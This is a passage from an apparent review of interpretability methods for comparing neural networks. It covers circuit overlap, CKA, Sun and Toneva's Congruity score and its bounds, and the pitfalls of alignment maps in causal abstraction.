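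A less consistent result came from the largest model, where circuits for common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer words, while circuits for rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common ones. The researchers attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. The pattern did not appear in a second task, which tested subject-verb agreement.

A control experiment shows that the method can detect a real difference. The researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised pairing, depending on the first token. Separate ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and circuits for different rules by 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

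They also swapped residual streams between bands at the final token. In the four larger models, the output followed the source at least 94% of the time, whether or not the bands matched. This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the swaps were at late layers, such as layer 23 of 24, where the stream probably already contains the chosen word. Replacing the whole stream there would change the output regardless of how the model had found that word.

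The paper also uses CKA to compare the full model's residual stream with the one produced when only a circuit's edges are intact and the rest are corrupted. The median CKA was at least 0.93, and at least 0.98 in models of up to 1 billion parameters. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the circuits preserve the model's geometry. But the corrupted prompts differ from the originals only in the last five words. A Pythia model doesn't attend to later words, so its activations at the first 16 words are identical in both cases, and including those positions would automatically raise CKA. The score should be compared with the CKA after removing the circuit and keeping everything else, a change that reduces accuracy to almost zero. If that CKA is also above 0.9, the high score has little to do with the circuit.

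These comparisons are all within one model, where "the edge from head 3 to head 7" refers to the same connection in both circuits. This correspondence also holds between a model and its fine-tuned copy. It doesn't hold between two separately trained models, so a researcher would have to match their components before computing overlap.

### When similar representations imply a shared algorithm

The causal comparisons so far have mostly been alternatives to scores like CKA. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) instead ask when similar representations are evidence that two models use the same algorithm. Many different circuits can carry out the same algorithm, so Sun and Toneva compare whole sets of implementations. They consider two descriptions of an algorithm equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

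Their procedure, Congruity, makes variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect how it does the task. It then checks whether a model's representation is closer to that of its own variant or to that of the other model. If both models use the same algorithm, each should be closer about half the time. Let $s$ be the number of times a model is closer to its own variant, over $n$ rounds with two comparisons each. Then:

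$$\text{Congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

The score is 1 if a model is closer to its own variant half the time, 0.2 if it is closer nine times out of ten, and 0 if it is always closer.

They first tested this on transformers whose algorithms they had written by hand. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 once. Four algorithms sorted the list and two counted. Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 over all pairings within the sorting group and about 0.01 between sorting and counting.

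On IOI, Congruity averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. These scores fit earlier circuit studies, which found consistent IOI circuits within each family and different ones across the two. This is encouraging, but models in a family also share training data and design, which could also make their representations similar. The procedure requires a known circuit, because researchers otherwise wouldn't know which components are safe to alter.

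Their theory gives bounds in both directions. Let $d_{\text{repr}}$ be the error in predicting each representation linearly from the other, and let $d_{\text{interp}}$ be the distance between the two sets of implementations. Then:

$$\frac{d_{\text{repr}} - (\delta_1+\delta_2+\Delta)}{\text{Lip}(\rho_1)+1} \;\le\; d_{\text{interp}} \;\le\; \kappa_1+\kappa_2+2\omega+d_{\text{repr}}+\delta_1+\delta_2+\Delta$$

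- $\Delta$ limits how much the models' outputs differ.
- $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ limit the error in predicting each layer linearly from the output, and the output from each layer.
- $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are the largest distances between two implementations of the same algorithm.
- $\omega$ is the part of the circuit that can't be recovered from the representation.
- $\text{Lip}(\rho_1)$ is the most that the step from circuit to representation can magnify a change.

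The left side means that very different representations imply different algorithms, provided the $\delta$ terms and $\Delta$ are small. The right side means that similar representations imply similar algorithms only if the $\kappa$ terms are also small. The $\kappa$ terms are large for a loose description such as "output the name that isn't repeated", which many different circuits satisfy. The theory thus makes precise the problem of levels of description that came up with modular addition.

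The conditions on $\delta$ are hard to meet with raw activations. In the eleven-direction example, the ten irrelevant directions have a total variance of 100 and can't be predicted from a yes-or-no output, so each $\delta$ is at least about 10. The linear prediction error between A and B is only about 1. The lower bound is therefore negative and the upper bound is above 20, so neither is useful. The bounds could become useful if the representation contained only the signals relevant to the task, which again requires knowing where those signals are.

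### What has to be chosen first

CKA requires running each network once on the same set of inputs. A causal comparison also requires a task, a measure of success and pairs of inputs that differ in a chosen respect. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, for example, replacing all the names with unrelated ones tests something different from changing which name repeats. Neither method can detect a change in a behaviour that nobody tested.

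Circuit searches also take a lot of computation and give inconsistent results. Finding the 75 circuits in Bayat Makou and colleagues' main experiment took about 736 hours of GPU time, in models far smaller than current ones. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three searches on the same band. Circuits found by a gradient-based method given the same number of edges overlapped with ACDC's by only 0.28 to 0.60. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs.

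Measured faithfulness depends on how researchers test the circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit, including edges that the search rejected. In the largest Pythia model, this raised the accuracy of the core shared by all five conditions by 0.85, from about 0.12. The results also depend on how researchers disable the other edges. Band-specific edges had a slight advantage on their own band, which was significant when the researchers replaced the disabled edges' values with values from corrupted prompts, but not when they used averages. With zeros, the advantage nearly disappeared, although zeros also left the larger models barely able to do the task.

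### Maps that can align almost anything

The most basic objection to causal comparison is that, if any map between a network and an algorithm is allowed, the network can be made to fit any algorithm that gives the right outputs. Sutter and colleagues showed this in 2025 under mild assumptions, according to Sun and Toneva's summary.

For example, the activations over a whole IOI prompt at the first layer of GPT-2 small are enough to identify the prompt, although the model has done almost nothing with it. A flexible enough map could therefore act as a lookup table that labels each set of activations with the correct name. To change the name to "Anne", it would return the activations of some prompt whose answer is Anne. Every intervention would then have the predicted effect, and we would conclude that the first layer had already solved the task when the map had solved it.

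Grant uses only rotations, reflections and scaling, which can't carry out such a computation. Under this restriction, however, two networks that store the same variable in differently curved arrangements will appear not to match.

Swapping activity along a rotated direction can still mislead. Suppose one neuron is +1 or −1 according to the answer, but the readout ignores it. A second neuron is always 0, but the readout would respond if it changed. The target state is (−1, 0) and the source state is (+1, 0). Along the direction that weights both neurons equally, replacing the target's value with the source's gives (0, 1). The swap succeeds because the second neuron now pushes the output towards the source's answer, through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. Grant acknowledges that MAS can't guarantee the removal of all such irrelevant activity, and he tries to limit it by swapping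 as few dimensions as possible.

Two checks would help. One is to repeat the search on an untrained network of the same design, where a high IIA would mean that the map, rather than anything the network learned, produced the score. The other is to compare the altered activations with those the network produces on real inputs. This second check would reveal the problem in the two-neuron example, because the second neuron is never 1 on a real input.
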